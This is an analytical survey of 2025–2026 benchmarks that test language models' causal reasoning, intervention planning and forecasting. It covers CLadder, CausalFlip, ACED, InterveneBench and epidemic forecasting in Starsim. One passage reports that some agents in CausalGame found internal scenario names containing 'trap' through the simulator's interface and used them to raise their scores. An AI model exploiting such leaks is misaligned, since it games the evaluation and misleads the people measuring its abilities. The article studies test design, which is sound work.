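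Shortcuts of this kind also don't explain all of the scores. In a deterministic counterfactual question, fixed rules link the events, and the model has to work out what would have happened if one of them had been different. The random forest did no better than chance on these questions. GPT-5.5 got 70% right when it answered at once and 94% when it reasoned first. It may have learned patterns that the forest's features miss, but such a large gain from reasoning suggests that it was working through the rules. Its advantage over the forest was smaller, about 12 points, on the indirect-effect questions, which concern the quantity in Pearl's third formula. These results are fair evidence that a 2026 model can calculate an indirect effect when it is given the graph and the probabilities, but an agent that is about to change a fishing quota has to work those out itself.

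Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on a separate set of counterfactual questions, from *CounterBench* (2025). Every commercial model, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. The near-chance scores suggest that skill on CLadder does not carry over, but they may partly reflect the prompt, which asked the commercial models for a one-word answer. In *CounterBench* itself, GPT-4o's score rose from 51.4% to 89.4% when a procedure led it through extracting the facts, inferring the hidden conditions, making the change and working forward.

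Clarke and colleagues suggest preventing shortcuts by keeping the question generator secret or, failing that, always reporting how well a simple classifier does. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) offers another safeguard, although it describes a system for training models, not testing them. A language model writes a causal system as a Python program, one variable at a time, and running the program gives the answers. After an intervention, the model in training must predict every variable the system generates, so it cannot succeed by guessing a single yes or no and must also know which variables stay the same.

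### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tries to make shortcuts lead to wrong answers by pairing similar questions about the same three events. In one pair, the first question is whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and the answer is no. The second is whether the monsoon will cause both, and the answer is yes. Other pairs reverse the answers, so the form of a question doesn't reveal which answer is correct. For example, typing practice does increase typing speed during the week when a city sets its budget, but budget week causes neither the practice nor the increase in speed.

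One question from each pair went into the training set and the other into the test set. A model that gives each test question the answer it learned for the most similar training question will be wrong. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, in several ways and tested it on 1,000 questions for each of three causal structures.

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Common effect |
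|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Answers and written reasoning | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Same, with the reasoning gradually dropped from the training target | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

The model trained on answers alone seems to have learned very little, since it did about as well as it had before training. Wang and colleagues take its low scores in the second row as a sign that it was relying on similar wording. The scores don't quite fit that explanation, because every test question has a nearly identical question with the opposite answer, so a model that relied wholly on matching would score close to zero.

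Written reasoning helped a lot with common causes and common effects. It helped least with chains, which ask whether one event affects another directly or only through a third. An agent needs to make this distinction to trace indirect effects. The reasoning was also fragile. When Wang and colleagues put the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning in every training example, average accuracy fell by 16 points for the model that learned to write out its reasoning, and by 9 points for the one whose training gradually removed the written reasoning. The paired design would suit larger models too, but these results come from a single three-billion-parameter model and are weak evidence about current frontier systems.

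### When records and experiments disagree

An agent advising a fishery might have thirty years of catch records that conflict with the results of two small trials. Xun built this kind of conflict into tests of small language models, with 25.7 million parameters, trained from scratch on artificial worlds with 5 to 12 variables. In each of 50 test worlds, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated even though raising X increased Y. The model read four records from a world and then predicted Y for several values of X set from outside. It got the direction right if its predictions rose with X.

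Some records are observations, and others are experiments in which somebody set X and noted what followed. Xun trained a separate model for each mixture of the two, using only questions about interventions.

| Records the model reads | Right direction | Roughly flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations and two experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four experiments | 41 | 5 | 4 |

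The reversals in the first row are understandable because observations alone are not enough to determine the effect when the confounder is hidden, and a negative correlation makes a negative effect a natural guess. The four reversals in the last row are no more than noise would produce, since Xun estimates that even someone who interpreted the experiments perfectly would get the sign wrong in about 9% of worlds.

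In the middle row, the model had experiments to use and still reversed the direction in 19 worlds. When Xun erased the observations from this model's input, it got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. When Xun kept the observations and doubled the number of experiments, it was right in only 4 of 8. The samples are small, but they suggest that the model could use the experiments and that the observations were overriding them.

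Xun also varied the share of interventional data in training from none to all, but gave the model only observations at test time. As that share rose, the predicted effects grew larger, but their direction did not become more accurate. Xun concludes that more interventional training data does not by itself teach causal direction. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because no amount of training could have supplied the information missing from the test-time observations.

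The pattern persisted at 0.93 billion parameters, with 31.8% reversals for mixed records and 6% for experiments alone. But the larger model barely responded to experiments, giving flat predictions in 33 of 50 worlds. Commercial models learn from ordinary text, including a great deal about why experiments are better evidence than correlations, and they may weigh the two quite differently. This would be easy to test by giving such a model the same trials with and without the historical records.

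### Adding up opposing effects

Questions about real interventions seldom come with probabilities, so some tests only require a model to say whether a change will make an outcome more or less likely. *Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses questions of this type, some of them from a benchmark called WIQA. Following earlier work, it leaves out the WIQA questions whose correct answer is "no effect". This makes scoring simple, but a model can never lose marks for predicting an effect that does not exist.

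One method has a language model draw a causal graph from the intervention to the outcome. Each link has a positive or negative sign, and multiplying the signs along a path shows whether that path raises or lowers the outcome. The method then weights the paths and adds them up, so it can account for opposing effects, which a single chain of reasoning tends to miss.

The difficulty is that each path's weight comes from multiplying the model's confidence in its links, not from the strength of the effects. Suppose the model is 90% confident in every link on the invented island of cats, rats and birds. The direct path, on which birds gain from losing a predator, gets a weight of 0.9, while the path through the rats gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The direct path has the larger weight even if the rats eat so many birds that the birds lose overall. Because every extra link reduces the weight, the sum is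 biased against indirect effects. Lan and colleagues send close or conflicting cases back to the language model for a decision, which may correct some of them, but the graph can't be used to determine which effect is larger without some estimate of strength.

### Open questions about chains of consequences

An open question lets the model describe the consequences in its own words. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) includes two such questions among 21 prompts on various abilities. In one, a volcano's ash halves the sunlight over a valley for several years, and the model has to trace the effects on plants, rabbits and foxes. In the other, a government puts a 50% tariff on imported microchips, and the model has to trace the effects over two years.

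The marking scheme gives one point for each order of consequence:

- first order: less sunlight means less plant growth, or the tariff makes chips dearer for manufacturers
- second order: with fewer plants there are fewer rabbits, or electronics cost consumers more
- third order: with fewer rabbits there are fewer foxes, or other countries retaliate

The nine large models in the study included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, and at least eight of the nine got full marks. Pei and colleagues infer that leading models are converging on a high level of causal reasoning.

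Two questions are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since the prompts contain most of the answers. The volcano prompt includes the facts that the rabbits eat the plants and the foxes eat the rabbits, along with a request for the immediate, medium-term and long-term effects on each. The tariff prompt lists chip users, consumer prices, foreign responses and jobs as things to consider. A model can earn all three points by following the outline. The food chain is also common in school textbooks, and all its effects run in the same direction, so the model doesn't have to judge which of two opposing effects is larger.

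The scheme requires at least one "plausible" consequence at the second and third orders. It doesn't require an estimate of how large an effect will be. It also doesn't deduct marks for wrong consequences, so a reply that listed fewer foxes along with ten things that would never happen could still get full marks.

Another weakness is that Claude Opus 4.1, which marked the replies, was also one of the models under test. It misread a score from a separate test in its written summary for Llama 3.1 405B. That model scored 1.00 on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's false claims. The score meant complete resistance, but the summary treats it as maximum sycophancy. The causal scores may still be right, but someone should check a sample by hand.

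A better version of the valley question would make the model work out the food chain. It could also use invented species and give the foxes a second prey that competes with the rabbits. The number of foxes would then depend on the strength of several links, and the tester could find the answer by running a simulation.

### Why long lists need a penalty

Without a penalty for false alarms, the best strategy on an open question is to list every consequence one can think of. Shu's policy benchmark shows how much this matters. Its 96 cases come from eight fields, among them housing, health, finance and digital platforms. Shu coded each case for seven channels, or kinds of trouble:

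- capture, when organised interests divert the policy to their own ends
- gaming, when people exploit loopholes
- burden shift, when costs move to people less able to bear them
- instability, such as a backlash
- uncertainty about the effects
- irreversibility
- distributional risk, or harm to particular groups

Each case also has scores for direct benefit and for the authorities' capacity to carry out the policy. A method must then choose whether to implement, modify, pilot or block it.

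Recall is the share of real problems that a list of warnings includes, and precision is the share of its warnings that identify real problems. The method that flagged every channel in Shu's audit had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.42. Shu then limited the method to the two or three channels it rated highest.

The last two columns below, calculated from those precision figures, show the average points per case if each correct flag earned one point and each wrong flag lost either one point or a quarter of a point.

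| Channels flagged | Recall | Precision | Points if an error costs 1 | Points if an error costs 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.00 | 0.42 | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Top three | 0.85 | 0.68 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| Top two | 0.74 | 0.79 | +1.1 | +1.5 |

The best list depends on the penalty for errors. If each error deducts a full point, flagging everything is the worst of the three options, but if it deducts less than about 0.3 points, flagging everything is the best. In general, when an error deducts c points, an effect is worth listing only if the chance that it is real exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1 and 20% when c is 0.25. A tester who cares most about not missing a disaster can reasonably choose a low penalty, but should tell the model what it is, because the penalty affects how many effects the model should list.

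Shu's headline score gives recall the largest weight, 42%, and has no term for precision, so a method that flags everything is guaranteed at least 42% of the marks. The separate audit corrects for this with a combined measure of precision and recall, which is higher for the top two channels (0.67) than for all seven (0.53).

This evidence can inform the design of a test, but it doesn't show how well language models foresee harm. Even the method labelled "generic LLM critique" is a fixed rule applied to variables that Shu coded, so its score of 0.77 doesn't measure the performance of any real model. Much of the hard work is also done before the rules are applied, because someone has already read about the policy and rated its risk of gaming. An agent would have to notice that risk for itself.

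A test of language models would have an extra problem measuring precision, because a predicted effect that is missing from the answer key may be false, or it may be real but unrecorded. In a simulation, the tester can check which is true. With a historical policy, a judge could mark a model down for a consequence that happened but that nobody wrote about. One partial remedy is to give the model a fixed list of possible effects, including some that did not occur, and ask for the probability of each. The score then depends only on effects that somebody has investigated, and a model can't raise it by writing more.

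### Designing a study of a policy

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from 744 published studies of real policies. The model reads about a policy, its setting and the aim of the research, then proposes a way to measure the policy's effect. It must specify what to compare, which variables to use and which assumptions must hold. A grader compares the proposal with the published study's design and can give partial credit. Because models may have read the older papers, the main results use only the 74 published in 2025.

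GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score of the models working alone, 0.578 out of 1. It scored 49.3% on choosing the statistical design, compared with 54.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. When Shi and colleagues had several copies of a model divide the work, with one writing code and another criticising the results, GPT-5.1's overall score rose to 0.665.

Of the 74 test studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, the method of comparing changes in two groups that the New England fisheries study used. Always giving that answer would therefore have scored 56.8% on choice of design, counting each choice simply as right or wrong. No model working alone scored that high, and Shi and colleagues do not discuss this baseline.

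However, a model can get a low score for a workable design because the answer key contains only the published method. Researchers can often study a policy in more than one sound way, and they choose partly according to the data they can get. Specialists would have to judge the alternative designs on their merits to tell the workable ones from the bad ones.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they test research design and not the accuracy of estimated effects, so even a perfect score would not demonstrate foresight. A model could earn full marks on the New England programme by proposing to compare its fishers with Mid-Atlantic ones before and after 2010, even if it could not predict whether the idled boats would move south. An agent with this skill could help people find out what a policy had done. To test whether it can predict a policy's effects, researchers have to ask it for the effect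 itself and compare the answer with the result of a real experiment.

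## Experiments in which the agent must find a hidden cause and fix it

A written question specifies which variables matter and usually what to compare. An agent with a real problem has to work that out, often by trying things and watching what happens. Several research groups have therefore built simulated systems with a hidden causal structure, in which an agent runs experiments and then recommends a change. The simulator can calculate the result of any intervention, including ones the agent never tried, so the researchers know exactly how good the recommendation is.

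### A failing greenhouse

The ACED-REPAIR test in *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) has 540 simulated production systems, or worlds, in ten fields including greenhouse farming, clinical care and data centres. In every world something has cut output, and the agent has to find the cause and recommend a fix. It starts with a report on the problem and a list of about 25 controls it can set and 26 signals it can measure. Some controls, called levers, act on the cause. The rest relieve symptoms, do harm or do nothing.

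In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at about 12.1 pulses a day when the best rate is 25.6. The wrong rate makes a micronutrient unavailable to the plants, which damages the leaves through steps the agent cannot observe. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing the cause, and three other controls lower the yield when used above a certain dose. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because of a hidden confounder, the planting cohort. Correcting the irrigation raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

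Chen and colleagues assign the causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses helps the agent little. Irrigation, for example, may have no effect on yield in the next greenhouse. This prevents the agent from recalling the answer, but it also removes the background knowledge that anyone predicting the effects of a real policy would use.

On each turn, the agent can do one of four things:

- measure signals and control settings on 400 units of the system as it currently runs
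- set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400 units and observe the results
- run Python code on the data it has collected
- submit its answer

The agent has 15 experiments and 32 turns. On each turn it sees only the latest result and its notes from the previous turn, although its code can still access the earlier data.

To score the recommended fix, the simulator applies it and calculates the true objective, J. The agent never sees J. Its experiments return a reported outcome, which follows J in most worlds but can mislead. Write U(a) for the average value of J under intervention a, U(∅) for its value if nobody intervenes, and a* for the best fix that a computer search could find. The score of a recommendation â is then:

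B(â) = max(0, (U(â) − U(∅)) / (U(a*) − U(∅)))

Doing nothing or making things worse scores 0, and the pass mark is 0.9. If yield is the true objective in the greenhouse and correcting the irrigation is the best fix, the available gain is 350 grams. To pass, a recommendation must then bring the yield to at least 690 + 0.9 × 350 = 1,005 grams, so the agent has to choose the right control and get the dose roughly right.

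The fix rate is the share of worlds in which the recommended fix passes. Chen and colleagues count a world as "accepted" only if the agent also explains the problem by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause (leaf necrosis in the greenhouse), identifying the misleading correlates and giving the direction in which each lever works.

### Nine ways to be misled

Chen and colleagues tested twelve models on 54 of the worlds, six for each of nine causal structures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest acceptance rates, 43% and 32%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models stayed below 4%. The top three rates are each averages of three runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol's runs ranged from 22% to 43%.

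Fix rates are higher than acceptance rates, and they vary enormously between structures:

| Structure | Why a fix based on correlations fails | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | Something that merely correlates with the outcome looks like its cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Selection | The records leave out some units, which distorts the correlations | 58% | 56% | 50% |
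| Confounded reversal | The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Instrument only | The cause is hidden, and only one setting reaches it | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Dose window | The effect is greatest at a middle dose | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Competing causes | The loss has two separate causes, so curing one is not enough | 2% | 6% | 0% |
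| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms the other, and there is a second cause to fix | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The Claude figures come from 60 worlds per structure, and the GPT figures come from six, each run three times. A gap of 10 or 20 points between two GPT figures could therefore easily be noise, but the sharp drop on competing causes and hidden subtypes is far too large to be noise.

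The trap in the invented fishing records is a confounded reversal. Quota cuts looked harmful because managers made them in bad years. An agent that follows the records raises the quota when it should cut it, but it can discover the mistake by trying both.

The surrogate trap resembles a policy that improves an official statistic without improving what the statistic is supposed to measure. The high fix rates show that agents usually found the real fix, but they may overstate how often agents recognized the trap. If the misleading control has no effect on the true objective, an agent can recommend it alongside the real fix and still pass.

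When there are two competing causes, the agent has to fix both. If they were equally important, an agent that fixed one would score about 0.5, which counts as a failure, as does fixing neither. The fix rate therefore doesn't show how often agents fixed only one. Chen and colleagues report that agents rarely recommended fixes for both. An agent that stops as soon as output improves will miss the second cause.

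A treatment that harms one hidden subtype can still look mildly useful on average. Suppose a treatment adds 100 grams to the yield of half the plants and takes 80 grams from the other half (invented figures). The average gain is 10 grams, but treating only the plants that benefit would raise the average across all plants by 50. The agent can tell the two kinds apart by a measurable marker, but it has to think of splitting the data. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right policy for the subgroups in three of its 60 worlds, but each time it left out the fix for the second cause. The structure therefore combines two difficulties, finding the subgroups and fixing the second cause, and a score near zero doesn't show which of them caused the other runs to fail.

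People also find combined causes harder than separate ones. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults four objects and a machine that some of the objects could switch on, and let them choose their own tests. 48 of 51 people identified both the objects and the rule when any one of the right objects was enough, compared with 34 of 51 when the machine needed all of them together. GPT-5 succeeded in 24 of 24 trials with the first rule and 22 of 24 with the second, while the weaker o4-mini fell from 18 to 6.

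### When the question is already posed

Agents do much better when they are told what to investigate. In ACED-QUERY, the second part of the test, the agent can again request data and run experiments, but it has to answer a specific question within four turns. The easiest are yes-or-no "qualification" questions, such as whether one named variable affects another. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of these right in at least one agent set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 96% and 100% across set-ups, yet it was accepted in only about 2% of the ACED-REPAIR worlds. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can be good at answering causal questions it is given and still be bad at finding what is wrong with a system.

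The comparison is imperfect because ACED-QUERY has no hidden variables and guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right. The models also rank differently. GPT-6 Astra was the best at repairs but got only 62% to 94% of the qualification questions right.

ACED-QUERY's decision tasks offer a closer comparison. Some of them require an action that improves the outcome in every subgroup, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 11 of 12 of these right in each of three set-ups. But it repaired none of the 60 hidden-subtype worlds, where nobody had mentioned subgroups. The repairs were also harder because they needed a separate treatment for each subgroup and a second fix, but a gap this large still suggests that much of the difficulty is realising that subgroups matter.

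Agents often fail to avoid a side effect even when the task names it in advance. Other decision tasks require an action that improves one outcome without harming a protected one. In one, the agent must speed up the detection of disorders in a screening programme without adding to the burden of false positives. Across all 17 models, the success rate on such tasks was 45% to 55%, depending on the set-up, compared with 78% to 81% on the subgroup tasks.

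### A script that does almost as well

Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple script with the same budget of experiments. It takes one batch of observations, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome, and tests the top three in both directions. It then searches for the best dose of the one or two most effective controls. The script fixed 51% of the 54 worlds, compared with an average of 53% for GPT-6 Astra and 13% for setting controls at random. On all 540 worlds, the script fixed 52.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%.

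The script never fixed a world with competing causes or a hidden subtype, so it must have fixed about two-thirds of the worlds with the other seven structures, including some designed to defeat agents that rely on correlations. It can do this because it tests what the correlations suggest before it recommends anything. A fix rate of about 50% is therefore no evidence that an agent understands how the effects arise.

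The script had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory, while the agents depended on their notes. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history of its conversation, its fix rate rose from 50% in its first run to 65%, and its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. The same change did not raise GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rate. A good agent can therefore beat the script, but the standard test partly measures note-taking.

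### Where investigations stop

Because the simulator can grade every experiment as if it were the final answer, Chen and colleagues could see how far each investigation got. These are the shares of worlds in which a model reached each stage in its first run:

| Model | Tested a true lever on its own | Also in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
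|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| All twelve models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

The GPT-6 models nearly always tested the right levers. Their failed answers mostly lacked a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 often failed earlier, by never testing a true lever alone or testing it only in the direction the misleading records suggested.

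Changing one thing at a time is not always enough to separate direct effects from indirect ones. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find which variables affect an outcome directly. To do this by experiment, an agent must change one variable while holding the others fixed, or it will measure the variable's total effect. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ready-made data for 15 systems. It identified exactly the right direct causes in 14 systems when the experiments had held the other variables fixed, but in only 9 when they had not. The total effect is usually the right measure for deciding whether to act. But an agent that confuses it with the direct effect will be wrong about what happens when something blocks the indirect path, as when managers cap the sprat catch before cutting the cod quota.

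Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the agents' errors in linear systems to poor experiments and very few to misreading the results. That figure leaves out the observational data the agents had bought. When the researchers also counted what a suitable regression on those data would have revealed, the share fell to about 31%, because in many cases the agent already had the evidence and never analysed it.

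### Working fixes and wrong explanations

An agent can repair a system without knowing what was wrong with it. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tests this with artificial organisms that have 20 invented genes, one hidden fault and three visible traits. Claude Opus 4.6 restored the healthy traits in all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly identified the fault in only 55%. Often it compensated for the fault by changing a gene downstream of it, which left the fault in place.

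Lack of evidence explains few of the wrong diagnoses. In organisms where experiments could tell the rival causes apart, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they reached the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions. To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues showed seven models the complete record of an investigation and two possible causes. When the record also listed the result each cause would produce in every experiment, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out those results themselves, accuracy fell to 51% to 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

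This is the most direct evidence about foresight in these studies, because working out what an experiment should show if a given gene is faulty means predicting the effects of an intervention. The models did this poorly even when they had all the data. However, they were older than the leading models in ACED, and newer ones may do better.

An agent can also predict well without knowing the indirect causal links. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents studied some crystals and then predicted the frequency of another crystal whose other properties they could see. With six variables and only past records to learn from, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal graph scored only 0.47 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. When it could also run experiments, its graph score rose to 0.80 and its prediction accuracy fell to 80%.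 An agent can predict the frequency from the properties that directly affect it, but to trace an indirect effect, it would also need to know how those properties affect one another.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a case in which a sensible precaution does indirect harm. The agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven parts, and it can examine only the drones that return. Most of these have damaged antennas. A working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so protecting the antenna gets more drones shot down. The agent can send out up to 200 drones in ten batches before it submits a design.

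Across 14 scenarios, some with different traps, the best of 30 models achieved a survival rate of 68%, compared with 78% to 85% for the best possible designs and 49% for the original design left unchanged. In about 10% of sessions with the antenna trap, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger one. Only 5% to 7% of all sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. In early runs, some agents found the scenarios' internal names, which included the word "trap", through the simulator's interface. Seeing the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 points in the affected trials, so the researchers removed this shortcut before collecting their main results.

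### Fixes that agents had not already tried

In ACED-REPAIR, agents almost never succeeded with a fix they had not already run. The published percentages imply that the twelve models recommended about 131 working fixes in their first runs, and that the agent had already run a working fix in all but about six of those cases, three of which came from GPT-6.1 Sol. Some agents may have correctly predicted that a fix would work before they tried it, but the test doesn't record forecasts, so it can't distinguish a good prediction from a lucky trial.

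The number of experiments also matters. With 30 instead of 15, Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate rose from 17% to 30%. With eight, its fix rate fell from 39% to 26%, although a drop of that size could be chance.

ACED-REPAIR is therefore a good test of whether an agent can discover effects by trial, but it shows little about whether the agent could foresee them. Every experiment uses a fresh batch, returns its results at once and does no lasting damage, unlike a trial on a real cod stock. Games in which agents learn the rules of a simulated habitat or business as they play also show little about foresight.

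When an agent cannot run experiments, it at least needs to recognise which questions the existing data cannot answer. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave agents a written description of a system and a fixed set of data, with no way to experiment. For some questions, the correct response was to decline to answer. Models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly still declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. On the more realistic of two exams, GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks marked simply right or wrong, including those where the correct response was to decline, while the other models passed between 59% and 81%.

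The repair tests would measure foresight better if agents had to record a forecast before each experiment. Gogleva and colleagues already include a step in which the agent must predict the result of a combination of changes it has not seen.

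## Forecasts of simulated worlds with and without an intervention

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026) tested 24 language models on forecasting alone. Each model read a description of a simulated world, which it could not experiment on, and predicted what would happen next, in some cases after an intervention. The idea is older than language models. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called FOCUS to improve people's judgements about what would have happened under other circumstances. Nobody can re-run real history, so the programme had hundreds of people predict the outcomes of complex simulations, according to IARPA's *Intelligence Value*.

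### Replaying the same moment a thousand times

The researchers run a simulation up to a chosen moment and save its complete state. They write a report on the current situation, the history of the main quantities and the events so far. The model reads the report and answers questions about the future. To find the true probabilities, the researchers restart the simulation from the saved state 1,000 times, changing only the seed, a number that determines the random events. If a city has an earthquake in 300 of the 1,000 replays, the true probability of an earthquake there is about 30%. To test an intervention, they apply it to the saved state and replay that version 1,000 times as well.

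Simulated worlds avoid two problems with real events. Real events happen only once, so researchers cannot observe them both with and without an intervention, and the outcome may be in the model's training data. A model cannot have memorised a simulation that the researchers ran privately after its training.

A model may already know the rules of a simulated world. Lee and colleagues tested models on 206 true-or-false statements about how Micropolis, the open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, works. Claude Fable got one wrong and left 8% unanswered, but it had also drafted the statements. Claude Opus 5, which had not drafted them, got only seven wrong. Good forecasts of these worlds may therefore depend partly on remembering how the program works.

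For yes-or-no questions, the benchmark uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q and the forecast is f, the average score over many replays is:

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term comes from chance and is the same for every forecaster. Subtracting it leaves the excess Brier score, (f − q)², which is zero for a perfect forecast. If a model gives the earthquake a 50% chance when the true figure is 30%, its average Brier score is 0.25, the best possible is 0.21, and the excess is 0.2² = 0.04. Replays remove the luck involved in scoring against a single history. With only one history, there would be a 30% chance of the earthquake happening, and the perfect forecaster would then score a worse 0.49 against the model's 0.25.

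For questions with numerical answers in the epidemic test, the model gives five percentiles, the values it estimates the outcome has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below. The penalty grows with the distance between each percentile and the outcome, but unevenly. For the 90th percentile, it grows nine times as fast when the outcome is above the stated value as when it is below. The true percentiles therefore get the lowest average penalty, and ranges that are too narrow or too wide get a higher one. Lee and colleagues average the penalty over the replays and subtract the average penalty for the true percentiles. They divide the remaining error by 200 people for forecasts to day 40 and by 300 for forecasts to day 60, so a score of 1 is an error of 200 or 300 people.

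### Vaccination on day 21

The epidemics run in Starsim, a program that simulates disease in individual people. Each of the four epidemics has a population of 5,000, and each person makes about six contacts a day. Infected people stay infectious for ten days on average and then become immune. The epidemics differ only in how easily the disease spreads. At the start, one case infects an average of 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 or 3.9 others. The model reads a report with these figures and the number of infections up to day 20, then forecasts how many more people will catch the disease by day 40 or day 60. The intervention version adds a sentence saying that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population will be vaccinated on day 21 and that the vaccine cuts the chance of infection per exposure by 95%.

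The vaccine directly protects the people who receive it. It also protects everyone else, because fewer infectious people are left to pass the disease on. In the slowest epidemic, 327 people are infectious on day 20 and 4,569 have never been infected. Each contact with an infectious person has a 3% chance of transmitting the disease, so the expected number of new cases is 6 × 0.03 × 327 × 4,569/5,000, or about 54 a day. About 33 people recover each day, so the epidemic is growing. Vaccinating half the population cuts new cases to about 28 a day, and the epidemic starts to shrink. Vaccinating a quarter cuts them to about 41 a day, so the epidemic still grows, but more slowly.

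These differences build up, and by day 60 the median number of further infections is 2,824 without the vaccine and 1,383 if a quarter of the population receives it. If the vaccine protected only the people who received it, there would be about 2,200. The vaccine therefore prevents about 650 infections directly and nearly 800 indirectly.

The table shows the errors, averaged over the four epidemics and both dates. It leaves out DeepSeek V4 Flash, which failed to answer three of the 24 questions.

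| Share vaccinated | Average of 23 models | GPT-5.6 Sol | Baseline that ignores the vaccine | Baseline with direct protection only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.08 | 0.27 | 1.46 | about 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 2.46 | about 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.02 | 4.67 | about 0.9 |

The baseline that ignores the vaccine predicts that infections will follow the pattern of the other three epidemics without vaccination. All 23 models beat it overall, although the four weakest did worse than it at 25% coverage. A model can beat this baseline just by forecasting the particular epidemic better. On a stricter test, 22 of the 23 models did better than they would have by repeating their own no-vaccine forecasts, so nearly all of them made some useful allowance for the vaccine.

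The last column is a rough calculation from the benchmark's published medians and is not part of the benchmark itself. It starts from the true median without vaccination, cuts the risk for vaccinated people by 95% and leaves everyone else's risk unchanged, so it includes only the direct effect of vaccination, not the indirect one. At 50% and 90% coverage, the average model did much better than this calculation. At 25%, the average model did about as badly, but a few very poor forecasters made the average worse, and 13 of the 23 models clearly beat the calculation.

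A model can score well without correctly predicting the indirect effect, because the score covers the whole forecast. If the model underestimated both the epidemic and the vaccine's indirect protection, the two errors could roughly cancel. Canceling errors can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's results, because its forecasts without the vaccine were also close, with an error of 0.31. If both forecasts were nearly right, the difference between them must have been too. This is good evidence that a 2026 model can predict much of an indirect effect's size, at least when it has the rules of the system.

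The average error was largest at 25% coverage partly because more people caught the disease, which left more room for error. By day 40 it was 239 people at 25% coverage, 142 at 50% and 78 at 90%, while the median number of new infections, averaged over the four epidemics, was about 1,240, 710 and 150 respectively. Relative to the size of the outbreak, the forecasts were worst at 90%, where the average error was about half the number of infections.

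The baseline for the forecasts without vaccination was harder to beat. It used the textbook equations for this kind of epidemic, which divide people into susceptible, infectious and recovered, and repeat the calculation above for each day. Using only numbers from the report, the equations came within 12% of the true median on every question. Only 7 of the 24 models beat them, even though the equations give a single number with no range around it. A perfect score may be impossible, because the replays start from details that the report leaves out, such as who is in contact with whom. But most models could have done better with the information they had, since the equations did so using only the report. An agent that can run code could solve the equations in a few lines. Lee and colleagues did not publish a version of this baseline for the vaccination questions, where it would have been more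 informative than one that ignores the vaccine.

Lee and colleagues also asked which of two regions would have more infections in total after one of them vaccinated 90% of its people. In all eight questions, the region that was behind on day 20 ended up ahead. A model could therefore get full marks by always choosing that region, and they left these questions out of their main results. Even so, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

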